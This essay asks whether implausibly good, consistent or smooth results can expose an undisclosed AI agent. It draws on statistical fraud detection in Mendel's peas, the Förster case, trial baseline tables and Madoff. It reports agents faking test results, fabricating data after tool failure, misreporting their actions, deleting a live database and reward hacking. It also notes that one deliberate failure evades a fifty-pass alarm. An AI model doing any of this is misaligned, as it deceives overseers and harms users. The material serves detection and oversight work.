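# Can Results That Look Too Good Reveal a Hidden AI Agent?

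## What does it mean for results to be too good?

A result is too good to be true when the process that supposedly produced it would rarely produce one so high or so regular. Statisticians have long used this idea to look for invented data. Classic examples are Gregor Mendel's plant-breeding results, which match his theory suspiciously closely, and the steady returns that the fund manager Bernard Madoff reported. The same reasoning might apply to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on their own by running programs, editing files and calling other software. An agent with access to a system can change the system's results without telling anyone. If the changed results look too good, someone who sees only the results might still notice that something is wrong.

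A monitored system is any process whose results somebody records and reviews, such as a factory line or a laboratory. A hidden intervention is an undisclosed action by an AI agent that changes the system's results or the record of them. Suppose a software team runs an automated check on its program every night, and the check passes about nine nights in ten. An agent with permission to edit the code could find and repair a fault before the check runs and tell nobody. This would improve the program but give the team a wrong idea of how reliable its own work is. Another agent could leave the fault alone and change the log entry from "fail" to "pass". The team would see the same unbroken row of passes in both cases. Western Electric, the telephone manufacturer, taught its engineers about this ambiguity in a 1956 quality-control handbook. When the recorded share of defective parts moves, either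 the parts have changed or the inspectors have changed what they call defective.

The quiet repairer is hypothetical, but in July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin complained that Replit's coding agent had used fake data, invented reports and false test results to hide bugs (Cybernews, *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users*, 2025). The agent also deleted a live database and told Lemkin that he could not roll the deletion back, but he then recovered the data by hand (Fortune, 2025). Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable, while the claim about the test results is Lemkin's own.

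A "hidden" agent here is an undisclosed one, and it need not plan to deceive anyone. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes runs in which a tool returned degraded data while signalling success. In 554 of 609 such runs, the agent repeated the call at most once, which the paper interprets as accepting the bad data as valid. Of those 554 runs, 27.8% ended in a fabricated answer.

### Fifty passes in a row

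Suppose the nightly check has now passed fifty times running. How worried should the team be?

The null model describes the results we would expect with no hidden intervention. Here, that means the check has a 90% chance of passing each night, and one night's result doesn't affect another's. Under this model, the average number of passes in fifty nights is 45, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 2.1. A z-score is the number of standard deviations between a result and that average, so fifty passes have a z-score of 5 ÷ 2.1, or about 2.4. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null model is true. For fifty passes, it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

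*Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a text for American judges, treats a z-score above 2 or 3 as making the null model "rather implausible". It also warns against reading the p-value as the probability that the null model is true. The calculation assumes an honest check, so it cannot by itself give the probability that the check is honest.

Suppose the team now decides to raise an alarm after fifty straight passes. A false positive is an alarm with no hidden intervention behind it, and this rule produces one in about every 194 fifty-night stretches without intervention. Power is the probability that the rule raises an alarm when there is a hidden intervention. The power is 100% against an agent that secures a pass every night, but below 8% against an agent that repairs only half the failures and so raises the pass rate to 95%.

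Getting from here to the probability of rigging takes two more numbers. One is the base rate, the share of monitored cases that really contain a hidden intervention. Put it at 1%, so that the odds of rigging before anyone looks at the data are 1 to 99. The other is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under the two explanations. Checks rigged to pass always give fifty passes with certainty and honest ones do so 0.5% of the time, a ratio of about 194. Bayes' rule combines the two:

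posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds = 194 × 1/99 ≈ 1.96

Odds of 1.96 to 1 are a probability of about 66%. Counting teams gives the same result. Of 1,000 teams in this position, ten have rigged checks, and all ten see fifty passes. About five of the other 990 also see fifty passes, by luck. So ten of the roughly fifteen teams that see fifty passes have rigged checks.

| Passes in a row | Probability if the check is honest | Probability that the checks are rigged |
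| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 35% | 3% |
| 20 | 12% | 8% |
| 30 | 4% | 19% |
| 44 | 1% | 51% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 66% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 99.7% |

These figures depend heavily on the inputs. If only one system in a thousand is rigged, the probability of rigging after fifty passes is 16%. If honest checks pass 99% of the time, fifty passes are not unusual, and they raise the probability only from 1% to 1.6%. The argument works for systems that fail fairly often when left alone, but it is very weak for reliable ones.

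### The paradox of unanimity

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) worked out the general form of this argument in *Too good to be true*. The researchers call it the "paradox of unanimity", according to a Phys.org news report, *Why too much evidence can be a bad thing* (2016). Their main example is a police line-up. In a fair line-up, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, figures based on an earlier experiment with eyewitnesses. The example assumes that one line-up in a hundred is biased, so that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. Starting from even odds of guilt, confidence rises until the third unanimous witness and then falls, without ever reaching 95%. By the thirteenth witness it is about 52%, barely above where it started. Thirteen witnesses would almost never all agree in a fair line-up,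 so their agreement probably means that the line-up was biased, in which case it is not evidence of guilt.

The researchers call the biased line-up a "hidden failure state" and ask how such a state affects the belief that the witnesses seem to support. The software team wants to know whether there is a failure state at all, but the arithmetic is the same.

Another of their examples is closer to a rigged check. Cryptographic software often needs prime numbers, and each round of a standard test catches a non-prime at least 75% of the time. Engineers repeat the test until the chance of accepting a non-prime should be as low as 2⁻¹²⁸. But a stray memory error can flip a single bit in the program and make it accept every number. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of that at roughly 2.6 in ten trillion over a month, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times larger than 2⁻¹²⁸. More rounds don't reduce this risk,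 because the broken program accepts a non-prime in every round.

It is unclear how far this carries over to real cases. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, also called *Too good to be true*, described the mathematics as interesting but noted that the paper contains no data on line-ups and seems to assume independence. One commenter added that witnesses can all make the same mistake because one man in the line-up has a striking feature, even if nobody has done anything wrong. Witnesses can also agree for good reason. In the University of Adelaide's *Overwhelming evidence?* (2016), Derek Abbott, one of the paper's authors, gave the example of witnesses whom the suspect had held hostage for a month, who should all recognise him.

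The independence problem also arises with AI. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that a panel of AI judges was unanimous on 43.2% of 280 items at first. The researchers then asked each judge to take a second careful look, without showing it the others' verdicts, and unanimity rose to 83.6%. That jump would be hard to explain with a null model that treated each verdict as a separate coin toss, even though nobody had rigged the results.

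The calculation for the fifty passes has a similar weakness, because it allowed only two explanations. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the team has fixed the underlying problem, so that the check now passes every night for honest reasons. With the same data, the probability of rigging after fifty passes drops from 66% to about 15%, and this third explanation becomes the most likely at 77%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) make the general point in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value tests every assumption in the model together, so a very small one does not show which assumption is wrong.

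Kaye and Stern describe a court case in which a casino claimed on its insurance for theft by employees. Its craps tables had kept 6% over eighteen months when the expected figure was 20%, a gap far too large for chance. The judge accepted that something was wrong at the tables, but other kinds of cheating could explain the figures just as well, and the casino had not ruled them out. The software team can sensibly use fifty passes as a screen, a quick first test that picks cases for closer inspection but proves nothing alone. The closer inspection means reading the record of what the agent did. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues for this because correct final outcomes can conceal shortcuts or harm along the way.

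### Four kinds of anomaly

Fifty straight passes are an anomaly of level, meaning that the results are better on average than is plausible under the null model. Level is the obvious thing to monitor, but an agent that improves results only slightly may never shift it enough to be noticed.

The spread can be too small even when the average is exactly right. Suppose the team counts passes in ten successive batches of fifty nights and gets 44, 45 or 46 every time. Genuine counts should vary more than that, and ten batches this close together turn up about once in 700 tries. Excess consistency means that results agree with each other or with a theory more closely than chance allows, as Mendel's do. Smoothness means that a series over time varies less, or has fewer bad periods, than its source should produce. Macmillan's *Are the numbers too good to be true?*, a page from a statistics textbook,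 describes a student who hands in a lab report that matches the theory exactly, when the instructor knows that neither the equipment nor the student is that accurate. Western Electric's shop-floor rule for small spreads treated fifteen points in a row within one standard deviation of a chart's centre line as unnatural. The company's handbook gives an innocent explanation for the pattern, which is that the sampling has drawn systematically on two or more different sources.

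The average and spread of results can look normal even when the distribution has the wrong shape. An agent that repairs only results that fall just short of a pass mark leaves a gap below the mark and a pile above it. The handbook has a rule for charts whose points avoid the middle. It flags eight points in a row that are all more than one standard deviation from the centre line, with some on each side. If the results follow the usual bell curve, a run of eight points has about a one in 10,000 chance of meeting this rule.

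Luck may explain very little of a result above the ceiling, which is the best result that honest work can reach. Suppose the answer key to a 100-question test contains three mistakes. Someone who answers every question correctly scores 97, so a score of 100 suggests that the person has seen the key. The strength of such evidence depends on how the ceiling was established. Honest work cannot beat a proved ceiling, but a measured ceiling contains some error, and a ceiling that experts only believe in may be beaten by better work, in which case the alarming result is a discovery.

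Looking for all four kinds at once raises the risk of a false alarm. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing heads on all of its first ten tosses, but as Kaye and Stern note, a run of ten is likely to appear somewhere in a few thousand tosses. Similarly, a monitor that runs several tests on many series will eventually find something odd in an honest system.

### What is known about AI agents directly

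The arithmetic alone does not settle whether such tests can reveal a hidden AI agent. Tests developed for human fraud and cheating may not work on an agent, which need not leave the traces that a person leaves when inventing numbers. The tests also make errors, at a rate that depends on the null model and on a base rate that is hard to know. An agent may also be able to avoid them. In the rigged nightly check, one deliberate failure in fifty nights is enough to keep the fifty-pass alarm from going off.

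Most of the evidence on these points is analogy, drawn from scientists, fund managers and chess players, as well as the line-up and the casino. But there is direct evidence that agents misreport results. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tool had failed asserted a value the tool had not returned, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state the agent could report cut this rate to roughly a tenth. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users reported. In 679 of them (10.3%), the agent gave a false account of its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of fifteen files untouched, though it had reported otherwise. Neither figure is a base rate for ordinary use, because the first covers only cases where a tool failed and the second covers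 only failures that users reported.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of research agents, has the example closest to faked laboratory data. An agent running Anthropic's model Claude received an empty dataset, reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, and made up vibration and temperature figures to match. The benchmark describes such inventions as internally consistent, meaning that they do not contradict themselves. Data can meet that standard without being excessively consistent, so it is unclear whether a statistical test would have caught them.

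There is less direct evidence on detection. For *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), staff at the evaluation group METR picked out anomalously high-scoring runs by OpenAI's model o3 on a set of AI research tasks. They inspected these runs by hand for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring or the setup instead of doing the task as intended. *Detecting AI Assistance in Abstract Complex Tasks* (2025) studies something closer to hidden help. An AI assistant took part in a search task, and trained observers could not distinguish the resulting data from unaided human work. A neural network correctly identified whether the assistant had taken part about 86% of the time. The network had no built-in knowledge of how the assistant worked, but it was trained on data from the task, and a team facing an unknown agent may have no such data.

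## How do tests for excess consistency work?

Most statistical tests flag results that fall too far from a theory's predictions. A test for excess consistency uses the same calculation but flags results that match the predictions too closely. All the cases below involve human researchers, so they apply to AI agents only by analogy.

### Mendel's peas

Gregor Mendel crossed garden peas between 1856 and 1863 and counted how many offspring showed each form of a trait. His theory predicted simple ratios, such as three round seeds to every wrinkled one. In one experiment he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones. An exact 3:1 split would have been 5,493 and 1,831.

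The chi-square statistic measures the size of this gap. For each category, take the difference between the observed and expected counts, square it, divide by the expected count, and add up the results:

(5,474 − 5,493)² / 5,493 + (1,850 − 1,831)² / 1,831 ≈ 0.26

If the theory is right and the counts differ from its predictions only by chance, a comparison of two categories gives a chi-square of 1 on average. With more categories, the average rises to the number of counts that are free to vary, known as the degrees of freedom. A value of 0.26 for two categories is unremarkable, because about 39% of honest experiments would fit at least this well.

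The statistician Ronald Fisher looked at all the experiments together. Fisher (1936), in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, added up their chi-squares and asked how often chance would produce so small a total. This is called reading the left tail of the distribution. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, reprint his results:

| Experiments | Average chi-square under chance | Mendel's chi-square | Probability of a fit at least this close |
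| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3:1 ratios | 7 | 2.14 | 5% |
| 2:1 ratios | 8 | 5.17 | 26% |
| Two traits together | 8 | 2.81 | 6% |
| Ratios of egg and pollen cells | 15 | 3.67 | 0.13% |
| Three traits together | 26 | 15.32 | 5% |
| Sample of single plants | 20 | 12.49 | 10% |
| Total | 84 | 41.61 | 0.007% |

The total is about half its expected value. Fisher put the probability at 7 in 100,000. Pires and Branco got the same chi-squares but a lower probability, about 2 in 100,000, from a million simulated repetitions. The difference is probably because Fisher calculated by hand. A standard approximation of his day, √(2χ²) − √(2n − 1) with n degrees of freedom, gives a z-score of −3.80, which corresponds to 7 in 100,000.

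Fisher also noticed that some of Mendel's data agreed with a slightly wrong prediction. To find out whether a plant carried a hidden recessive trait, Mendel grew ten of its offspring and looked for the trait among them. But a carrier has a 5.6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of producing ten offspring that all lack the trait, so Mendel should have misclassified some carriers as pure. Among 600 plants tested this way, he should have recorded about 222 as pure. He expected 200 and reported 201. A later experiment produced a similar match, and Fisher thought luck this good across both would occur once in 444 trials. Careful work would have brought the count closer to 222, so good technique can't explain the agreement with 200.

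Fisher concluded that someone had falsified the data from most of the experiments, and suggested it might have been an assistant "who knew too well what was expected". If he was right, a helper altered the record without the knowledge of the person in charge, which is the human counterpart of a hidden intervention.

An unusually close fit can also have an innocent explanation. Pires and Branco suppose that Mendel repeated an experiment whenever the fit was poor and reported only the better attempt. If he did this whenever the p-value fell below about 0.2, the probability of a total as low as his rises from 2 in 100,000 to about 34%, and every published count would still be genuine. They chose 0.2 because it fits the data best, so the good match is not evidence that Mendel worked this way. He did describe repeating one experiment after a disappointing 60:40 split, but he published both results.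 He also mentioned further experiments without giving their counts.

Ellis, Hofer and colleagues (2019), in *Mendel's pea crosses*, deny that there is anything to explain. They argue that Mendel may have scored two traits on the same plants, in which case Fisher should not have added their chi-squares as if they were independent. This seems a weak defence of the total, because dependence changes how much the total varies but not its average of 84. They also argue that in the later experiment Mendel could have checked more than ten offspring per plant, since the trait was visible in seedlings, which would bring the correct prediction closer to Mendel's.

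Ellis and colleagues get their most striking result by adding four plants that Mendel had described as extreme cases. In one version of the data, this raises the chi-square from 48.9 (expected 84) to 86 or 91 (expected 88), depending on how they treat one experiment. But the four plants contribute about 41 of the new total. Mendel picked them out of roughly 500 because they were extreme, so I would not treat them as four ordinary results. Ellis and colleagues reply that the other single plants in the data were not a random sample either.

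Sussmilch, Ross and Reid (2022), in *Mendel*, describe leading pea geneticists as still divided. One of them, Norman Weeden, checked whether peas naturally follow the ratios more closely than chance predicts, and data from later breeders showed that they don't. He thought Mendel had left out too few results to explain the close fit. The remaining explanations were biased scoring of doubtful plants and falsification by an assistant, and Weeden ruled out neither. The fit was closest for traits he considered hard to classify, as one would expect if someone had scored doubtful plants in the theory's favor.

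Fisher's test assumes that the theory gives the right ratios, that the experiments are independent and that all of them are reported. A very small left-tail probability means that so close a fit would rarely occur by chance under these assumptions. It indicates that at least one of them is false or that someone adjusted the counts. After almost ninety years, choosing between those explanations still depends on evidence about how Mendel worked.

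### P-values that are too high

Mendel's theory predicted exact ratios, which few theories do. The reversed Fisher method instead starts from the p-values of several tests. If a test's null model is true, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A handful of p-values from genuine data should therefore include some low ones, and a set bunched near 1 means the data fit the null model too well.

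Fisher's original method combines p-values to detect an excess of low ones. The reversed version replaces each p with 1 − p, as in *Using statistics to detect potential data fabrication (WCRI 2015)*, a contribution to a research-integrity conference:

χ² = −2 × [ln(1 − p₁) + ln(1 − p₂) + … + ln(1 − pₖ)]

One test for excess consistency combines the p-values from k independent tests using the formula −2 Σ ln(1 − p). If only chance is at work, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, and p-values close to 1 make it larger. Suppose five comparisons have p-values of 0.88, 0.90, 0.92, 0.95 and 0.97. None is remarkable alone, but together they give 26.9, compared with an average of 10. A value at least that high would occur by chance about once in 370 tries.

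The calculation makes sense only if each null model is true. Real differences between groups push p-values toward 0, which can hide data that are otherwise too regular. A one-sided test in the wrong direction gives p-values near 1 even when the data are genuine.

In *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, Hartgerink, Voelkel and colleagues (2019) asked researchers to make up results for a well-known psychology experiment, then compared 39 invented sets with 36 that were presumably genuine. The reversed Fisher method performed poorly, and how well it did depended on which tests went into it. This is one of the few direct trials of such methods, and it suggests that a method that worked in one famous case may not work in the next.

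### The Förster case

In 2012 an anonymous complainant accused the social psychologist Jens Förster, then at the University of Amsterdam, of reporting results that were too regular to be real. The complaint covered three papers with 40 experiments and 2,284 participants, according to the abstract reproduced in Error Statistics' *Who ya gonna call for statistical Fraudbusting?*. Each experiment had three groups, and Förster's theory predicted that one would score low, one medium and one high. In experiment after experiment, the middle group scored almost exactly halfway between the other two, although the theory did not predict even spacing.

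The complainant's test, called delta-F, fits a straight line to the three group averages and then fits each average separately. The improvement from the second fit, divided by the variation within groups, measures how far the averages deviate from a line. If the true averages are evenly spaced, this quantity follows a known distribution, and the complainant used its left tail to calculate the probability of results at least this close to a line. The probabilities for the three papers were 1 in 179 million, 1 in 128 million and 1 in 2.35 million. Ten papers by other psychologists did not show the same pattern.

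In *Fake-Data Colada* (2014), Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, who co-write the blog Data Colada, apply a simpler version of the test to Förster's 12 studies, from the paper with odds of 1 in 179 million. For each study, they measured how far the control group's average was from the midpoint of the other two groups' averages, as a percentage of the distance between those two. For example, if the control group averaged 61 and the other two averaged 0 and 100, the control group would be 11% away. Across the 12 studies, the mean was 2.3%. I estimate from the reported group sizes and effects that chance alone should have made it about 15%, even if the true averages were exactly evenly spaced.

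Leif and Uri simulated the whole paper 100,000 times and never got an average as low as 2.3%. They assumed the true control average was exactly at the midpoint, which favored Förster because any other position would make such straight lines even rarer. The strength of the effect also barely changed from study to study, and no simulation matched that either. The two kinds of regularity were unrelated in the simulations, so the second is separate evidence.

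The odds suggest that the results are too consistent, but the exact figure is less trustworthy. The statistician Christian Hennig, commenting on the Error Statistics post, pointed out that people calculated the probability only after noticing the straight lines. The calculation doesn't account for other oddities they could have noticed instead. He also worried that the test assumes a continuous scale, while participants' scores were whole numbers. Hennig still thought that the data looked "pretty fishy", and even a thousandfold correction would leave odds of 1 in 179,000.

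Replication Index's *Further reflections on the linearity in Dr. Förster's Data* (2015) describes how the pattern could have arisen without fabrication, if someone had secretly dropped participants from the middle group. Förster denied doing anything like this. Leif and Uri thought there was no opportunity for this, because the studies all had the same sample sizes and measures.

LOWI, the Dutch national board for research integrity, considered other evidence besides the probabilities. Excerpts in Retraction Watch's *Förster report cites "unavoidable" conclusion of data manipulation* (2014) show that LOWI's expert found no straight lines when he analysed subsets such as men and women separately, which counts against the idea that the scoring scale had created them. LOWI also noted that Förster could not properly account for the raw data or explain convincingly how he had collected and processed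 them. It concluded that someone must have manipulated the results, and ruled out the research assistants, who did not know the hypotheses. Förster denied manipulation and said, in Retraction Watch's *Social psychologist Förster denies misconduct, calls charge "terrible misjudgment"* (2014), that the university's own commission had at first found no evidence of misconduct.

A wider investigation shows how much depends on the choice of test. According to Retraction Watch's *Yet another investigation casts doubt on Förster's findings* (2015), three statisticians examined Förster's publication record for the university in 2015. They classed eight articles, including the three from the original complaint, as showing strong statistical evidence for "low veracity", three as unclear and four as lacking such evidence. *Response to a Report Published by the University of Amsterdam* (2015), by Förster's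 co-authors Liberman and Denzler, objected that the report relied solely on statistics.

Besides delta-F, the investigators used a newer measure from Klaassen (2014), in *Evidential Value in ANOVA-Regression Results in Scientific Integrity Studies*. It compares how well two explanations fit the averages: that the groups are independent, as they should be, or that they depend on each other, which Klaassen takes to indicate fabrication. Matuschek (2015), in *Fraud detection with statistics*, found that the chosen alarm level of 6 gives a false positive in about 8% of honest experiments. Because the measure can never fall below 1 and the method multiplies the values from all the experiments in an article, an honest experiment can never reduce the evidence of manipulation, and about one in four at least doubles it. Using Matuschek's upper-bound formula, I calculate that ten honest experiments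 would produce a product above 100 more often than not.

Matuschek's alternative tests all the experiments in an article together. It gave probabilities below 1 in a million for the three papers in the original complaint. But another article that the investigators had put in the "strong" category got a probability of 25%, which is not evidence of excess consistency. In *Evaluating the Scientific Veracity of PhD Theses*, Koopman, Oort and Klaassen (2017) checked four doctoral theses that Förster had supervised. They found no evidence of low veracity in three of them and peculiar results in two chapters of the fourth.

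These tests need only published averages, standard deviations and group sizes. They can show that groups which should be independent probably aren't, but not how the dependence arose, as Matuschek notes.

### Standard deviations that are too alike

People who invent data may remember to vary the averages but forget to vary the spread. In 2013, Simonsohn used this to examine the work of two other social psychologists, Lawrence Sanna and Dirk Smeesters. The standard deviations they reported for different groups were too similar.

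For bell-shaped data, the standard deviation of a sample of n people varies from sample to sample by roughly σ/√(2n), where σ is the true standard deviation. Suppose a paper reports four groups of 20 people with standard deviations of 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2. If the true value is 10, the sample standard deviations should typically differ from it by about 1.6. Four values this close together would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

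Assuming that all the groups have the same true spread favours the accused, because real differences between groups would push the reported values further apart. The shape of the data matters more, because it can make the standard deviations similar even when nothing is wrong. For example, if about half the people in every group answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question, each group's standard deviation is close to 0.5. A simulation should therefore use the same scale as the original study. If the raw data are available, the simulation can sample from them directly.

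Hartgerink and colleagues found that tests for excess consistency separated invented results from genuine ones fairly well, provided the tests accounted for how similar the true spreads were. Checking for implausibly large effects worked about as well. In a second comparison, using individual scores, a popular method of looking for odd digit patterns did no better than chance.

### Baseline tables in medical trials

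These tests suit randomised trials unusually well because the trial's design supplies the null model. Researchers assign patients to treatment at random, so any difference between the groups at the start, such as in age or weight, should be due to chance. Most trial reports include a table of these baseline differences.

The anaesthetist John Carlisle calculates a p-value for each row of the table and combines them into one for the trial. A combined value near 1 means the groups are too alike, and one near 0 means they are too different. Both are suspicious, since someone inventing a table can err either way. Carlisle applied the approach to 168 papers by the anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii, whose trials had already drawn suspicion, and his analysis helped prompt an investigation. Journals eventually retracted 183 of Fujii's papers.

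In 2017 he extended the method to 5,087 trials in anaesthetic and general medical journals. He reported that a surprisingly high proportion contained patterns that chance could not plausibly explain. But his title referred to "data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling", and those other reasons are important when nobody already suspected the trials.

Some false alarms come from the way the table is written. Take two groups of 100 patients whose ages have a standard deviation of 10 years. If researchers round the average ages to whole years, I calculate that about 27% of honest trials will show identical averages and a p-value of exactly 1. Other false alarms come from the trial itself. Researchers often deliberately balance the groups on an important characteristic such as age, which makes them more alike than simple random assignment would. Height and weight are also correlated,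 so treating their p-values as independent counts much of the same chance variation twice.

The choice of test can also cause false positives. Carlisle's method works only for continuous measurements such as age, but other researchers have applied it to yes-or-no characteristics such as whether a patient smokes. *Testing baseline tables in trials for signs of fraud* (Barnett, 2025) explains why this is a problem, building on work by Daniel Tausk. For small tables of counts, researchers often use Fisher's exact test, which is conservative in detecting differences, so its p-values are too high on average.

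Suppose a condition affects 5% of patients, and each group has 100. The exact test gives a p-value of 1 whenever the groups' case counts are equal or differ by one. By my calculation, this happens in about 37% of honest comparisons. A method that treats high p-values as a sign of fabrication will therefore wrongly flag some honest results as too similar. When a p-value is exactly 1, the reversed Fisher formula also requires the logarithm of zero, which has no finite value.

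Barnett recommends the t-test, usually taught for continuous measurements, because its p-values behave much better here. He also offers a Bayesian test of whether the baseline differences are distributed as expected under randomisation. It works with averages and also with percentages, which made up over half of the statistics in a sample of more than 2,000 trials. His online tool can try to extract the tables from published papers.

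That makes mass screening easier, though Hartgerink and colleagues argue against widespread use of the tests, particularly automatic use, because error rates can be high when a test's assumptions fail. They recommend comparing suspect data with genuine data on the same topic. For a trial, that would mean other trials with similar patients and rounding. The Embassy of Good Science's *Forensic Statistics to detect Data Fabrication* advises authors to present their raw data. With individual records, an investigator can eliminate the rounding problem and check whether two suspicious rows reflect the same chance event.

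### Too many successes

A set of studies can also succeed too consistently. Even when an effect is real, a study may miss it by bad luck. A study's power is the chance that it detects a real effect, just as a fraud test's power is the chance that it detects real fraud. If ten independent studies each have 60% power, about six should find the effect. The probability that all ten do is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006.

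John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos introduced this comparison as the test of excess significance in 2007. The test adds up the power of all the studies to get the expected number of successes, then checks whether the reported number is too high. The psychologist Gregory Francis later applied the same reasoning to papers that reported several experiments, all or nearly all of them successful. Replication Index's *How Power Analysis Could Have Prevented the Sad Story of Dr. Förster* (2015) uses this reasoning to examine one of Förster's papers. The paper's abstract reported the predicted effect "in all experiments", and neither the reviewers nor the editor objected.

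The test's result depends heavily on power, which the tester usually has to estimate from the same published results. With 80% power, ten successes in a row have a probability of 11%, and with 95% power they are more likely than not. Published effects tend to be exaggerated, because studies that by chance found a large effect are more likely to be published. This makes the estimated power too high and the test too lenient.

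The main objection is that selective publication produces the same pattern. A researcher who runs about seventeen studies with 60% power can expect ten to succeed. If she publishes only those ten, every number in the paper is genuine, but the test will still flag it. Defenders of the test accept this and conclude that the published set gives a biased picture of the effect, whether someone left the failures out or turned them into successes. I think this is a good defence of the test as a reason to distrust a finding, but it doesn't support an accusation of fraud.

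Other evidence can sometimes help show whether selective reporting explains the results. Leif and Uri note that researchers who try several analyses until one works tend to get p-values just below 0.05, the usual threshold for publication, but all the p-values in Förster's 12 studies were below 0.0008. Selection is also less of a problem when every attempt is recorded automatically in a log that nobody can edit, as might be done for a nightly software check.

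The test can also miss invented results with large effects, because large effects make constant success unsurprising. In Leif and Uri's simulations of Förster's paper, all 12 studies succeeded together 45% of the time. A test that counted only successes would not have flagged the paper, even though the odds of its straight lines were 1 in 179 million.

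## How do analyses of implausibly smooth returns work?

A fund's monthly returns should rise and fall about as much as its investments do, and a bad month in the market should usually be a bad month for the fund. An analysis of smoothness compares the reported returns with what the stated investments would have produced. If the reported returns vary much less, someone may be averaging out the losses or inventing the numbers. Nearly all of this work concerns human fund managers and price-fixers, so it applies to AI agents only by analogy, though some research on pricing software studies AI agents directly.

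### Madoff's returns

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays investors with other investors' money instead of profits, until it collapsed in December 2008. Many of his clients had invested through feeder funds, which collected money and passed it on to him. One of these, Fairfield Sentry, reported returns for 215 months from December 1990. Sherwood News counted gains in 198 of those months and a loss of only 0.64% in the worst one.

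Madoff said he used a strategy called split-strike conversion. He would buy shares that tracked the S&P 100, an index of large American companies. He would also buy put options, which give their owner the right to sell at a set price and so limit losses. He would pay for these by selling call options, which give someone else the right to buy at a higher set price and so limit gains. The investor has no protection between those two prices, so if the put starts to pay after a 5% fall and the market drops 3%, the investor loses about 3%. The strategy therefore removes extreme monthly returns but leaves the ordinary ups and downs.

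Bernard and Boyle (2009), in *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*, simulated the strategy over the same 215 months. They used the broader S&P 500 index, set the options 5% above and below the market, and renewed them every month.

| | Average return per year | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairfield Sentry | 10.59% | 2.45% | 2.47 |
| Simulated strategy | 11.68% | 10.72% | 0.66 |
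| S&P 500 | 9.64% | 14.28% | about 0.36 |

The Sharpe ratio measures how much return an investment earns for its risk. It is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation. The figures imply that safe government bills paid about 4.5% a year, so Fairfield earned about 6.05 percentage points more. Dividing that by its standard deviation of 2.45 points gives a Sharpe ratio of 2.47.

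Fairfield's returns were suspicious because they varied less than a quarter as much as those of the simulated strategy. Its average return was not suspicious, since the simulation earned more. The simulation also overstated the strategy's return by pricing puts and calls alike, when in practice investors pay extra for protection against a fall. More realistic prices cut the simulated return by about five percentage points a year. According to *Quantitative tests pointed to Madoff fraud, says Riskdata*, the software firm Riskdata tried other option prices, maturities and renewal dates, and at best matched the index.

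Whether Fairfield had suspiciously few losing months depends on the null model. It had at most 17 in 215 months. A bell curve with Fairfield's own average and standard deviation would produce about 25, so 17 is low but not extraordinary. A bell curve with the simulated strategy's average and standard deviation would produce about 80, and 17 is roughly nine standard deviations below that.

Bernard and Boyle also calculated what the strategy could achieve in a standard mathematical model of option prices. With plausible market figures and the two options' strike prices equally far from the market level, its Sharpe ratio never exceeded 0.31. Its correlation with the index, which would be 1 if the two always moved in step, never fell below 0.73, but the reported correlation was only 0.3. They concluded that the reported returns were "theoretically impossible".

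An exceptional stock-picker could beat this ceiling, which assumes that the strategy is followed mechanically. Bernard and Boyle cite a calculation by Clauss, Roncalli and Weisang that Madoff would have needed to earn an extra 8.5% a year from stock-picking. Anyone that skilled would have had little need to buy so much protection. Still, the returns are stronger evidence that Madoff did not use his stated strategy than that he had no profits at all.

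### Who noticed, and why nothing happened

Harry Markopolos worked for a firm that sold a similar product, and its marketing department wanted him and his colleagues to copy Madoff's results, but they couldn't. In March 2001 he took his doubts to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. His submission, in an exhibit from the SEC (2001), uses figures from a different feeder fund, which had lost money in only 3 of 87 months, while the market had fallen in 26. In August 1998 the market fell 14.58%, and the fund reported a gain of 0.30%.

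Markopolos also checked whether the options market was large enough for the strategy. On one day in May 2000, all the outstanding call options on the S&P 100 at the Chicago exchange covered about $7.9 billion of shares. Madoff had somewhere between $3 billion and more than $7 billion to protect, so he would have needed a large part of the market.

Markopolos offered the SEC three explanations for Madoff's returns. Madoff might be extremely talented or lucky, his returns might be real but come from somewhere else, such as trading ahead of his brokerage customers, or he might be running a Ponzi scheme. Markopolos admitted that he had no hard evidence of fraud, but he asked the SEC to visit Madoff.

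Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How* describes traders, consultants and money managers who also questioned how the returns could be so consistent. Emails in the SEC's exhibits show that one investor was unsure how Madoff made money for his clients, and even less sure why he let them keep so much of it.

Markopolos sent the SEC a longer analysis in 2005. Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009) reports that one investigator had "qualms about a self identified independent fraud analyst". In an internal email, Lamore (2005), who had worked on the SEC's examination of Madoff, wrote that Markopolos wanted to make money from exposing a fraud and was on "a fishing expedition". The talk of a Ponzi scheme had worried Lamore at first, but reading the analysis reassured him that Markopolos was wrong. He thought that he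 and his colleagues understood Madoff's operations better than Markopolos did.

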